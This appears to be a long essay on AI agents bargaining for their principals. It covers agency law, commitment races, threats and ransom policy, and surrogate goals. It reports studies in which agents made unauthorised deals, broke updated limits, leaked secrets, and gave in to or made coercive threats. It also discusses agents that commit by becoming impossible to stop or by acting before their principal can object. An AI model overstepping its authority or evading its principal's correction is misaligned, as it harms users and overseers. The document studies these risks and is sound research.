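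Desai and Riedl agree that the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter a program, but they think Kolt overlooks the controls that software already has. An AI agent can buy something online only if the seller's systems accept the request, and those systems can limit what the agent does more reliably than the threat of a penalty limits a person. They would use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and train AI agents to respect the duty of loyalty. They also want agents to explain their actions, so that users can stop an action beforehand or reverse it afterwards.

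*Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that an AI system cannot be anyone's agent in the legal sense because it cannot make agreements or own property. It also cannot give a user undivided loyalty, because the companies that train, host and adapt the model also shape its behaviour. The paper favours treating the company that provides the service as the agent and making it fully responsible for what the system does. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, also worries about hidden principals behind AI agents, but would adapt agency law to deal with them.

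The clearest cases so far concern businesses whose chatbots made promises. An Air Canada chatbot told a customer he could have a discount, and the airline refused to give it. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that when a business's chatbot offers an unauthorised discount, the question is what the business led customers to believe the chatbot could do. A business that puts a chatbot on its official customer-service page has given customers some reason to trust the chatbot. A private person whose agent writes to a stranger may have said nothing to the stranger, so it is less clear when apparent authority would hold that person to a deal.

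### When the principal changes the limit midway

Revoking an instruction protects the principal only if the agent notices. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested this with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 252 negotiating situations. Each situation has seven versions, in which the counterparty uses different tactics, such as false urgency or an instruction hidden in a message. The agent has up to ten turns. It knows the worst terms its principal will accept and the range of terms that need the principal's approval first. In 30% of the situations, the principal tightens the limit at turn three. For example, a seller might raise the lowest acceptable price from $400 to $450.

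Liu ran 17 models with publicly available weights. After the limit changed, 15% of the agreements they reached were worse than the new limit. Most of these would have been acceptable a few turns earlier, since 13% of the agreements met the old limit but not the new one.

Liu counts a negotiation as a faithful success if the agent reaches the right outcome without breaching its duties of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. The models did this in 6% to 75% of negotiations, and a simple rule-based program did it in 92%. Of the 13,755 agreements the models made, 48% involved at least one breach. In 2% to 23% of negotiations, depending on the model, the agent made a deal or shared a document without the approval it needed, although asking would have taken only one turn.

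Many models also confused stating a limit with committing to one. One agent told an internet provider that its client would settle for $165, but would file a formal complaint if she could not get at least $145. She got $145, because the scripted counterparty in these tests always offers exactly the limit it is given, though most real counterparties are less harsh. The agent could have gotten her more by credibly committing to $165, but it only revealed that she would accept $145.

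Liu tested a program that checked one model's binding actions before they took effect, and it prevented nearly all of the model's unauthorised agreements. The rate of faithful success did not rise significantly, because the program did not read messages and so could not stop the agent from revealing secrets. Still, the result suggests that a principal can keep control of binding actions without relying on the model's judgement.

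Liu's scenarios are artificial. The models had at most about 120 billion parameters and did little or no reasoning before answering, so the strongest commercial models may do much better. The scoring also assumes the principal's newest instruction is always the right one to follow, but a real counterparty might have turned down another buyer because the agent had already named a price. If apparent authority applied, the principal might even have to honour a deal that broke the new limit.

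### Racing to commit first

An agent that always waits for its principal's latest instruction can lose to one that doesn't. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents that choose only by expected consequences can end up racing to bind themselves. Such an agent gives in to a credible demand whenever that is its best remaining option, so others gain by making their demands first. A driver who throws away the steering wheel in a game of chicken gains in the same way.

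An agent commits first if it commits before it learns, or works out, what the other agent has committed to, even if the other agent committed at an earlier time. An agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought much about the situation. Kokotajlo considers updateless reasoning an important example, because an agent that becomes updateless makes many commitments at once.

CLR, the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a simple case in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems can each lock in a demand for 60% of a contested resource, but neither can verify at once what the other has done. Suppose they split the resource evenly if neither locks in a demand, a system that hasn't locked in accepts 40%, and both get nothing if both have locked in. Let *c* be the chance that the other system has already done so:

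Lock in 60: 60(1 − *c*)

Wait: 50(1 − *c*) + 40*c* = 50 − 10*c*

Locking in is better for a system if the probability *c* that the other locks in is below 20%. If each locks in exactly 20% of the time, neither can gain by changing its behaviour. Both then lock in 4% of the time, which causes conflict, and each gets 48 on average, compared with 50 if neither could commit.

Agents that only want to be fair can also end up in conflict. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. Suppose two farmers are dividing 100 units of water, and the second can use no more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives each farmer 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each farmer the same fraction of the most that farmer could get, which is 100 units for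 the first and 50 for the second, so the first gets about 67 and the second about 33. If each farmer's agent has committed to the rule that favours its own side, their demands add up to about 117 units, and each agent judges the other's demand unfair.

One objection is that any system clever enough to make such commitments would see the danger. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early may lead a system to do so before it has learned or thought enough to see it. The systems would all benefit from waiting until they knew more, but each gains by committing sooner. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, while an AI system could do it by changing its code. He adds that some AI systems may have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. He is not certain that the problem is large.

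*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post, argued that a system could escape outside influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thinks the proposal might have a narrower use in keeping a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

A commitment race is especially bad for principals because asking them takes time. If an agent phones the farmer before choosing a rule for dividing the water, the neighbour's agent may choose one first. The farmers might end up in a dispute neither wanted, even if each would have been happy with either rule.

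### Restricting what agents can lock in

Paul Christiano would like AI systems to handle competition while people take their time to decide what they want. He worries that people could use AI to lock in a view before they have thought it through, and he is most inclined to address this with what he calls "paternalistic" restrictions on some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make easier.

If only one side in CLR's example gives up the power to lock in a demand, the other can safely take 60. A rule of this kind can make both sides give it up, which a single principal cannot do, and each then gets 50. In some cases, a waiting period before a demand becomes binding might be enough. Each side could see the other's demand and withdraw its own, and the agents would have time to consult their principals. Each side would still have some reason to hold out in the hope that the other withdraws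 first. But an immediately binding commitment could also rule out a better arrangement that nobody had thought of yet.

Restrictions could also block useful agreements. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. Suppose two farmers each rely on a spring, and exactly one spring will fail this summer. The farmer whose spring survives will have 100 units of water and the other will have none. If the value of water is the square root of its amount, the two possible arrangements come out like this:

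No agreement: 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5

Binding agreement to share: √50 ≈ 7.1

Both farmers gain by agreeing in spring, but the lucky one would gain by backing out in August. A rule that made them wait until they knew more would prevent the deal. So the case for restricting commitments is strongest when they are made mainly to get ahead of the other side, and weakest when both sides have agreed to them.

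### Whether a correctable agent can commit

Suppose an agent always stops or changes course when its principal tells it to. A counterparty can still rely on the agent's word to some extent, depending on how likely the principal is to step in. Consider a seller who ships goods that cost 80 after the agent promises to pay 100 on delivery. If *k* is the chance that someone orders the agent not to pay, the seller gains on average when

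100(1 − *k*) > 80

which requires *k* to be below 20%. A principal with a reputation for keeping promises could easily meet that standard.

The seller may also have to consider the other companies that can change what the agent does. Suppose the user, the app's developer and the company that trained the model each have an independent 5% chance of stopping the payment. The chance that at least one does is about 14%, and the seller ships the goods. If each chance is 10%, it rises to about 27%, and the seller refuses to ship.

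A principal can do better by placing the commitment outside the agent. In the Alice and Bobble example, Bobble's share of an honest investment is $25,000, while stealing Alice's money would bring in $150,000. Suppose Bobble leaves a deposit with a third party, who will give it to Alice if her money disappears. With a deposit of $125,000, Bobble would gain the same amount from stealing as from honesty, and Alice would end up $25,000 ahead either way. With a slightly larger deposit, Bobble would gain more from honesty. Bobble can still give the agent any order, and Alice doesn't need to inspect the agent's code. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* notes that software agents already use cryptographic commitment devices with millions or billions of dollars at stake, but it also warns of security problems.

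A deposit or a cancellation fee can make an agent's promises credible while leaving the principal free to stop the agent. The principal gives up only the power to avoid paying for stopping it, which is usually all a counterparty needs, and knows the largest possible loss in advance. If the agent instead made its promises credible by becoming impossible to stop, the principal could not intervene even if the agent had misunderstood its task.

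A deposit works only if someone sets it up beforehand and a third party can tell whether the agent kept its promise. Neither condition holds in counterfactual mugging, which comes without warning. An obedient agent gains nothing there from reasoning updatelessly if Omega expects the principal to overrule the agent.

If the agent pays within a second of Omega's request, Omega can predict the payment because the principal has no time to object. The agent has then become credible only by acting before its principal can correct it.

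## Whether to yield to threats against the principal

An agent that acts before its principal can correct it could also refuse a threat before the principal has a chance to pay. Suppose criminals copy a company's customer files and threaten to publish them unless the company pays, and the company's AI agent reads the message first. If the agent refuses and the criminals publish the files, the company suffers a loss that it might have preferred to pay to avoid.

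### Threats, warnings and hard bargains

Someone makes a threat when they say they will harm another person unless a demand is met, and their only reason to do the harm would be to back up the demand. In a simple case from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, two people own $10,000 each. One has a button that would destroy all of the other's money and cost her $500. She says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

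Several other statements sound like threats of this kind. A neighbour who says a shared dam will burst unless the farmer pays for repairs is giving a warning, because without repairs the dam will burst whatever the neighbour wants. A seller who will walk away unless the buyer pays $400 is driving a hard bargain, and a buyer who refuses is no worse off than before they met. If the woman with the button would not spend $500 to press it after a refusal, her threat is a bluff.

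Payoffs alone do not distinguish threats from bargains, since in both cases one side gives the other something to avoid an outcome that is worse for both. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares each act with a "default option", which might be what the person making the threat or offer would do if they were maximising their own utility. Extortion threatens to leave the other person worse off than the default, while trade leaves both better off.

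People can disagree about the default that separates a threat from an offer. Suppose an upstream neighbour wants 40 in return for an open sluice gate. This is a threat if the gate has always been open and an offer if it has always been shut. The answer is less clear if the neighbour opened the gate last year as a favour, or shut it last month to have something to sell. Using the speaker's self-interest as the default also has odd results. A complete egoist would not help a stranger in an emergency, so a law that punishes failure to help would technically extort help from the egoist, although most people gain from having such a law.

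An agent deciding whether to refuse can ask whether the counterparty would still do the harm if it had known all along that the agent would refuse. The woman with the button would not, because pressing it costs her $500 and gains her nothing. A creditor who threatens to sue over an unpaid bill probably would, because a court will award the money. Refusing to pay cannot deter that creditor, however firm the agent is known to be.

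### A threatener who predicts the answer

Suppose that yielding to a threat costs the principal 40 and an executed threat costs 100. A potential threatener predicts whether the agent would yield, and is right with probability *q*. It makes the threat only if it predicts yielding, and always carries the threat out if the agent refuses. Before any threat arrives, the expected losses are:

Policy of yielding: 40*q*

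Policy of refusing: 100(1 − *q*)

An agent that yields faces a threat when the prediction is right, while an agent that refuses faces one only when the prediction is wrong. Refusing is the better policy when *q*, the probability that the prediction is right, is above 5/7, or about 71%. When *q* is 95%, yielding loses 38 on average and refusing loses 5.

If *y* is the loss from yielding and *h* is the loss from an executed threat, the threshold is *h*/(*h* + *y*). In the button example it is 10,000/11,000, or about 91%. Small demands backed by large harms are therefore the hardest to refuse, so a clever threatener will demand little.

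Once the threat has arrived, yielding loses 40 and refusing loses 100. CDT and ordinary EDT both recommend yielding, for the same reasons they recommend not paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. An updateless agent may refuse and so lose 100 in a case where deterrence has already failed.

A CDT agent also refuses some threats. If the threatener would carry out the threat with probability *e*, refusing loses 100*e* on average, which is less than the 40 lost by yielding when *e* is below 40%. Reputation can also give the agent a reason to refuse. Yielding saves 60 now, but refusing is better if yielding would lead to more than 1.5 further demands of 40 on average. Updateless reasoning makes a difference mainly when the threat is credible and nobody else will learn how the agent responded.

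The target can also make threatening less attractive. The woman with the button gains $1,000 if the man pays and loses $500 if she has to press it, so threatening is worthwhile as long as she thinks the chance of refusal is below two-thirds. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the man his own button, which destroys $2,000 of her money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it in reply, she loses $2,500 by pressing hers, and the threat is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of refusal is below 29%. If she presses hers anyway, he loses another $1,000 by retaliating.

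Better prediction does not clearly favour the threatener or the target. A threatener who foresees a refusal makes no threat, but a target who foresees that the threatener has already committed may give in, which is a form of commitment race. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even for agents that can simulate each other perfectly. It also mentions an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because it can commit first and rely on the better predictor to notice the commitment.

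### Threateners who ignore predictions

Some threateners don't try to predict anything. A criminal may send the same demand to thousands of companies, and a kidnapper may want publicity as much as money. Let *s* be the share of potential threateners who threaten everyone and always carry out the threat when refused:

Policy of yielding: 40*q*(1 − *s*) + 40*s*

Policy of refusing: 100(1 − *q*)(1 − *s*) + 100*s*

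If the other threateners predict with 95% accuracy, the expected loss is 38 + 2*s* from yielding and 5 + 95*s* from refusing. Refusing is better only while *s* is below about 35%.

| Share of threateners who ignore predictions | Average loss from yielding | Average loss from refusing | Their share of the threats a refuser receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38 | 5 | 0% |
| 10% | 38.2 | 14.5 | 69% |
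| 20% | 38.4 | 24 | 83% |
| 50% | 39 | 52.5 | 95% |

The last column shows why a good policy of refusal can look like a failure. When 20% of threateners ignore predictions, five out of six threats that reach a refusing agent come from people it could never have deterred, and each refusal costs 60 more than paying would have. The agent's record doesn't include the threats it prevented, so a principal who looked only at that record would conclude that the agent should pay. To see the benefit of refusing, the principal has to compare targets with different policies.

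### What ransom policies have achieved

The American and British governments refuse to make concessions to terrorists who kidnap their citizens, while several continental European governments have paid ransoms. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers at least 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage from 2001 onwards. Among those held by jihadist groups, 81% of hostages from EU countries other than Britain went free, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans.

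If their governments' policies explain the difference, those policies did the hostages serious harm. What their countries gained is less certain. New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens kidnappers took: 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons. But these totals do not show how many Americans kidnappers would have taken if the US government had paid ransoms.

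Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, modelled how the rate of kidnappings changed over time in three groups of countries that differ in how often they make concessions. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more from 1978 to 2013.

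Both findings could be true, and a rough calculation suggests their combined effect. Suppose a country refuses to pay, and 75 of its 100 kidnapped citizens do not go free, the same share as for the Americans. If paying raised the number of kidnappings to 187 but only 19% of the hostages did not go free, about 36 people would remain unfreed. On these figures, kidnappings would have to nearly quadruple before paying left more people unfreed. The calculation leaves out the ordeal of the extra hostages and whatever the kidnappers do with the money. It also assumes that ransom policy explains the whole gap in release rates, though jihadist groups may have had other reasons to treat Americans worse.

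Ransomware, in which gangs lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment, is a more recent test. The share of victims who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025, according to the analysis firm Chainalysis, cited in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Yet claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, reports a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026 and a rise in the number of active gangs.

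This counts against the claim that refusing to pay deters attacks, but does not refute it. The median payment rose by 368% in 2025, to nearly $60,000, and the gangs' total revenue hardly changed, so attacking remained profitable. Gangs may also not know who will refuse until they have broken in. The count of attacks relies partly on the gangs' own claims, and they have more reason to name a victim who has refused. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been if victims had kept paying at the old rate.

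Some gangs select victims who have a lot to lose. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, describes one such gang in its quarterly report *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). The group, Silent Ransom, targeted prominent law firms and threatened to expose their legal records. A few very large payments, mostly over stolen data, raised the average payment in the second quarter of 2026 to $1.88 million, while the median was $150,000.

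In the threat model, paying ends the threat, but this is often untrue of stolen data. When police broke up the LockBit gang in 2024, they found data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 another gang stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid for their deletion, but a separate group turned out to have samples. Only 15% of Coveware's clients facing a threat over stolen data alone paid in that quarter. If paying fails 20% of the time, and the principal then loses 100 as well as the 40, the average cost of yielding rises to 60. Refusing is then the better policy if *q* is above 62.5%, though paying still looks better once a credible threat has arrived.

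Paying can also look cheaper in hindsight. Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* describes two casino companies that gangs attacked within days of each other in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million, and the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million over ten days of disruption. Coveware's security chief says that victims still bring up the comparison. If those figures were the true costs of each choice, refusing would have been the better policy only against gangs that could predict with at least 87% accuracy whether a victim would pay.

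A law can make refusal easier to predict. On 3 December 2026 the British government said it would ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. It argued in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) that criminals would then have less reason to attack them. This argument needs only causal reasoning, since passing the law would cause gangs to expect refusal. Other organisations could still pay, and Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, notes that ministers dropped an earlier plan to make victims get a licence before paying. The ban might therefore protect hospitals partly by sending gangs to private companies.

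### How current models respond to threats

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested how language models respond to threats from other AI agents. In one setting, two assistants arranged a meeting for their users. Each user's preferred hour clashed with something important in the other's calendar, and one other hour suited both. In the coercion runs, one assistant had to hold out for its own user's preferred hour, and could put a permanent review on the other user's professional record or report the other assistant for misconduct. In the persuasion runs, it could use only arguments.

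| Model under pressure | Accepted the other side's hour, no pressure | Accepted, persuasion runs | Accepted, coercion runs | No meeting, coercion runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1% | 47% | 79% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8% | 62% | 73% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 13% | 83% |

The choice of model greatly affected what the user got, but the threats may have mattered less than the table suggests. Gemma and GPT-5.4 mini often gave in to an assistant that only argued and refused to change its position. Two of the six models assigned to make threats, both versions of Claude, almost never made one. An error also stopped the coercion runs after eight messages instead of the intended twelve, so some runs that ended without a meeting might otherwise have ended in a concession.

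The results also do not show that Sonnet 4.6 was following an updateless policy, since a habit of resisting pressure would produce the same behavior. Its firmness had a drawback, because failing to meet was worse for both users than meeting at the hour that suited them both. Sonnet proposed a compromise in only 27% of the coercion runs, compared with 94% of the persuasion runs. No user had said whether keeping an hour free was worth the risk of a permanent bad review.

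In three other settings, the target of the threats was a reviewer with written rules for approving computer code, research reports or plans for handling personal data. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion in 80% of cases and said in 77% that it had no bearing on their assessment, even when rejection put a named person at risk of harm. None of the approval messages gave a threat as a reason for approving. Smith and colleagues suggest that the other agent's arguments may have persuaded the reviewers, or may have let them give way without appearing to back down. Threats may have been easier for the reviewers to set aside because they had a standard to apply, while the scheduling assistants had only a user's preference, but the settings differ in too many ways to be sure.

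### Who may decide to refuse

Suppose 1,000 principals each face one potential threatener that predicts their agent's response with 95% accuracy. If all the agents refuse, 50 principals lose 100 each and would rather have paid, even though any of them who cared only about the average outcome would have chosen an agent that refuses beforehand. They are in the same position as the principals who lose the coin toss in counterfactual mugging.

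Some principals would prefer a policy of paying even before any threat is made, because a large loss can hurt them disproportionately. Suppose a principal owns 100 and values money at the square root of the amount. Refusing is then the better policy only if *q* is above about 82%, compared with 71% for someone who values every unit equally. An agent that wants to base a refusal on its principal's ex ante intent therefore needs to know how averse the principal is to large losses, as well as how accurate the threatener's predictions are.

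Insurance could remove much of this conflict when the loss is purely financial. If the 1,000 principals each put 5 into a fund that compensates victims of executed threats but never pays ransoms, each principal loses only 5. Once a threat arrives, paying the ransom costs another 40 and refusing costs nothing more, so even a CDT agent refuses. No fund can make up for a hostage's death or the publication of someone's medical records.

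Refusal also benefits people other than the principal, because threats become pointless if most targets are known to refuse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares measures against extortion to a public good, which everybody would like others to provide. The supplier of an AI model has a particular interest in refusal, since a gang that finds the model yields for one customer can try the same threat on the rest. But a principal does not, just by hiring an agent, agree to lose 100 for the sake of the supplier's other customers. If the supplier wants its agents to refuse for everyone's benefit, the principal should at least know this before choosing one.

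North Carolina's law banning ransom payments by public bodies is one example of an explicit mandate. A state official told The Record that the law takes the decision "off the table". According to Government Technology, a state task force helps victims restore their services, so the government that requires refusal also helps deal with the consequences. The same article reports that researchers who study hacking doubt such laws will reduce attacks.

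A private principal can also write a mandate. A test prompt in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tells an assistant to work only for its user, ignore bluffs and trivial threats, and always give in to highly effective ones. This is roughly the policy causal decision theory (CDT) recommends once a threat has been made. A threatener who read the prompt would learn to make severe and believable threats.

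The instruction "never pay" is simpler, but it doesn't specify what counts as a threat, how large a loss the agent may risk, or whether the principal can change the instruction after a threat arrives. If the principal can change it, a competent gang will expect that, as Omega would, so the agent gives up little by showing the principal the demand before answering. An agent with no instructions should be especially reluctant to refuse without asking, because most principals facing a credible threat would rather lose 40 than 100.

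## Redirecting threats so that carrying them out does no harm

An agent facing a credible threat can refuse and risk the harm, or yield and give something up for nothing. In 2016 Caspar Oesterheld proposed making refusal less harmful by changing what the agent cares about before any threat arrives. Tobias Baumann published the idea in 2017 and named it "surrogate goals", according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

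### A goal for threateners to aim at

Suppose an AI agent handles a shop's dealings with other businesses. A rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the shop unless the shop pays it $400. The advertisements would cost the shop $1,000 in lost sales. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* describes how the shop could have prepared by telling its agent to treat the rival burning $100 as exactly as bad as the rival spending $100 on the attacks. The rival could then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refused to pay and the rival carried out this threat, the shop would lose nothing.

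The rival does equally well from either threat. Say the agent gives in to 60% of threats of both kinds:

Rival's average gain, either threat: 0.6 × $400 − 0.4 × $100 = $200

Shop's average loss, threat of advertisements: 0.6 × $400 + 0.4 × $1,000 = $640

Shop's average loss, threat of burning: 0.6 × $400 + 0.4 × $0 = $240

The shop still pays $400 in six cases out of ten. Baumann accepts this in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. He wants to prevent the damage done when threats are carried out, and expects other measures to deal with the extortion itself.

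The two threats are equally profitable, so the rival has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The shop can give it a reason by making the agent care very slightly more about the burning. The shop could also make the agent less willing to give in to threats of advertisements, but the agent would then respond differently to a rival that had never noticed the surrogate goal.

Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should leave threats about as attractive as before. If burning money were easier or legally safer than running the advertisements, the shop would receive more threats. If it were harder, threateners would be worse off and might punish the shop for adopting the surrogate goal by targeting something it really cares about. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that an exact match is unlikely, since neither side usually knows precisely how attractive each threat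 is.

### Why the rival has to believe it

The rival will threaten to burn money only if it believes that the agent minds. If it thinks the goal is a pretence, it will threaten advertisements as before, and the goal will not protect the shop. Credibility is hard to establish once the agent has adopted the goal, because an agent that minds burned money has a motive to hide it. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the goal before adopting it, or building it into an AI system from the start. A rival able to run a copy of the agent could check whether the goal is real.

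A surrogate goal may also fail because the shop's owner can overrule the agent. If the rival threatens to burn $100, the owner would let it burn and tell the agent to keep the $400. A rival that expects the agent to ask the owner will therefore threaten advertisements instead. So a surrogate goal works only if the agent serves the owner's ex ante intent and the owner cannot overrule it at the last moment. An obedient agent has the same difficulty in counterfactual mugging.

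### Two countries and a desert

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) generalised the idea. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how principals instruct their agents that leaves every principal at least as well off, no matter how the agents would have played the original game.

In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that turns out to contain oil. Each can demand the desert or yield, with or without raising an army. The table gives Aliceland's payoff and then Bobbesia's.

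| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | Demand, army | Yield, army | Demand, no army | Yield, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Yield, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Yield, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries send armies to back their demands for the desert, they fight a ruinous war. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts. It trusts the commission's judgement but cannot predict what the commission will do, or even assign probabilities to its choices.

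The parliaments could instead tell their commissions to raise no army, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The commissions would then play this game:

| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | Demand, no army | Yield, no army |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, no army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Yield, no army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The −3 in the corner is only an instruction. The parliaments themselves value that outcome at 1 each.

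To prove that both countries gain, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the commissions. First, a commission never picks an option that does worse than another option no matter what the opponent does, and deleting such options would not change how it plays. Second, commissions play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

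In the first table, either option with an army beats either option without one in every column. By the first assumption, the commissions would have used only the four cells at the top left. Those cells contain the same numbers as the replacement game, so by the second assumption the commissions make matching choices in both. Each outcome of the original game then turns into another:

| What the commissions would have done | What they do now | Parliaments' payoffs before | Parliaments' payoffs now |
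|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand, with armies | Both demand, unarmed | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Aliceland demands, Bobbesia yields | The same, unarmed | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields, Bobbesia demands | The same, unarmed | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | The same, unarmed | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country is worse off in any row, and both gain 4 wherever there would have been a war. If each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments don't need to know that probability, or any other, to see that the change is worth making.

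Each parliament has to make its instruction apply only if the other gives the matching one, and otherwise default to an armed demand. Otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour and collect 5. With this condition, the two instructions form a program equilibrium, like the matching programs at the well.

Some improvements need only one principal to change its instructions, as the shop did. A principal that can bind its agent could also try to gain more by committing to a hard demand, so that the other side gives in. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the other side may retaliate against a commitment that leaves it worse off, but has no reason to retaliate against an improvement for everyone.

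### Getting each side to join

Both parliaments gain if both adopt the new instructions, but each still has to prefer adopting them. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé studied this question in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), for players who do have probabilities and maximise expected utility. Their players submit programs that can respond to one another. A "renegotiation" program first bargains as its owner would have anyway. If bargaining fails and the other program also renegotiates, each proposes less destructive outcomes, and they accept one if their proposals match.

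In CLR's 2026 *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, for example, DiGiovanni suggests that two AI systems could keep their original demands but, if talks failed, accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* shows that, under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each player prefers to use such a program and is then sure to get at least as much as in its least preferred trade. Among the four armed outcomes in the desert, that minimum would be 0, the payoff from yielding to a demand, compared with −3 from war.

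### Promises that others can check afterwards

These schemes are demanding for the counterparty, who has to verify what a delegate values or how a program would have behaved in other circumstances. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) looked for improvements that rely on promises anyone can check by watching what happens. The simplest is a promise not to take certain actions at all. Another is a "token game", which they explain using the example of two countries disputing a sea passage.

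Each country can claim the disputed part of the passage with an announcement or by sending its navy. The countries first promise to carry out a particular lottery for each possible pair of choices. Then, instead of acting, they write their choices on paper and reveal them at the same time.

| Choices | Payoffs if they act directly | Average payoffs from the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
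| First sends navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| First announces, second sends navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2, so the new game has the same structure as the old one and the countries should play it the same way. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 in the last row, but their formula gives −4.) The 5 and 2 come from letting one country take the whole passage, including the other's established waters, which is worth 8 to the winner and −1 to the loser. The first country wins with a probability of two-thirds:

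First country: 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × (−1) = 5

Second country: 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 8 = 2

A court or a concern for reputation could enforce the promise, since everyone can see whether the countries followed the lottery. The players can also choose for themselves, without delegates. An advantage for an AI agent is that it never has to care about something its principal doesn't. But the token game only makes war less likely. An average payoff of −4 requires an even chance of joint control or a naval war. Because the payoffs are real, two navies must remain a bad outcome, or the countries would stop playing as they did before.

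### Choosing among improvements

A game may have several safe improvements, and the principals may disagree about which to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a second kind of unarmed demand. If both countries make it, Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert. Aliceland would prefer instructions that replace war with this outcome, while Bobbesia would prefer the original ones. If each insists on its favourite, they are bargaining again, and failure to agree leads to war.

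Oesterheld and Conitzer advise a principal to accept whichever improvement the other side proposes, unless that proposal could itself be safely improved. The best improvements in games like this all remove the war, so even the more accommodating country gains. This advice seems right, but someone still has to make a proposal. In a symmetric game, a symmetric improvement is the natural one to propose.

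### Surrogate goals in language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, published in April 2026, tested whether a language model can respond to a threat to burn money as it would to an ordinary threat. It used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations old, so the exact error rates are weak evidence about current models.

The experimenters wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a place in its business directory. Each scenario has a second version with a threat to burn the same amount of money, and a third with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. They collected 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in.

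They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer both kinds of threat alike.
- A three-step procedure had the model detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as the ordinary threat it replaced, and answer the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
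- A variant of that procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Because the conversations are separate, the model answers without the information that the threat is harmless to its user. With that information, it might be less likely to give in. This possibility is also a reason to doubt Oesterheld and Conitzer's second assumption when the delegates are language models, which may respond to the story around a game as well as to its payoffs.

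Fine-tuning matched the two kinds of response best, the three-step procedure came a close second, and the plain prompt did much worse. But GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, which left usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

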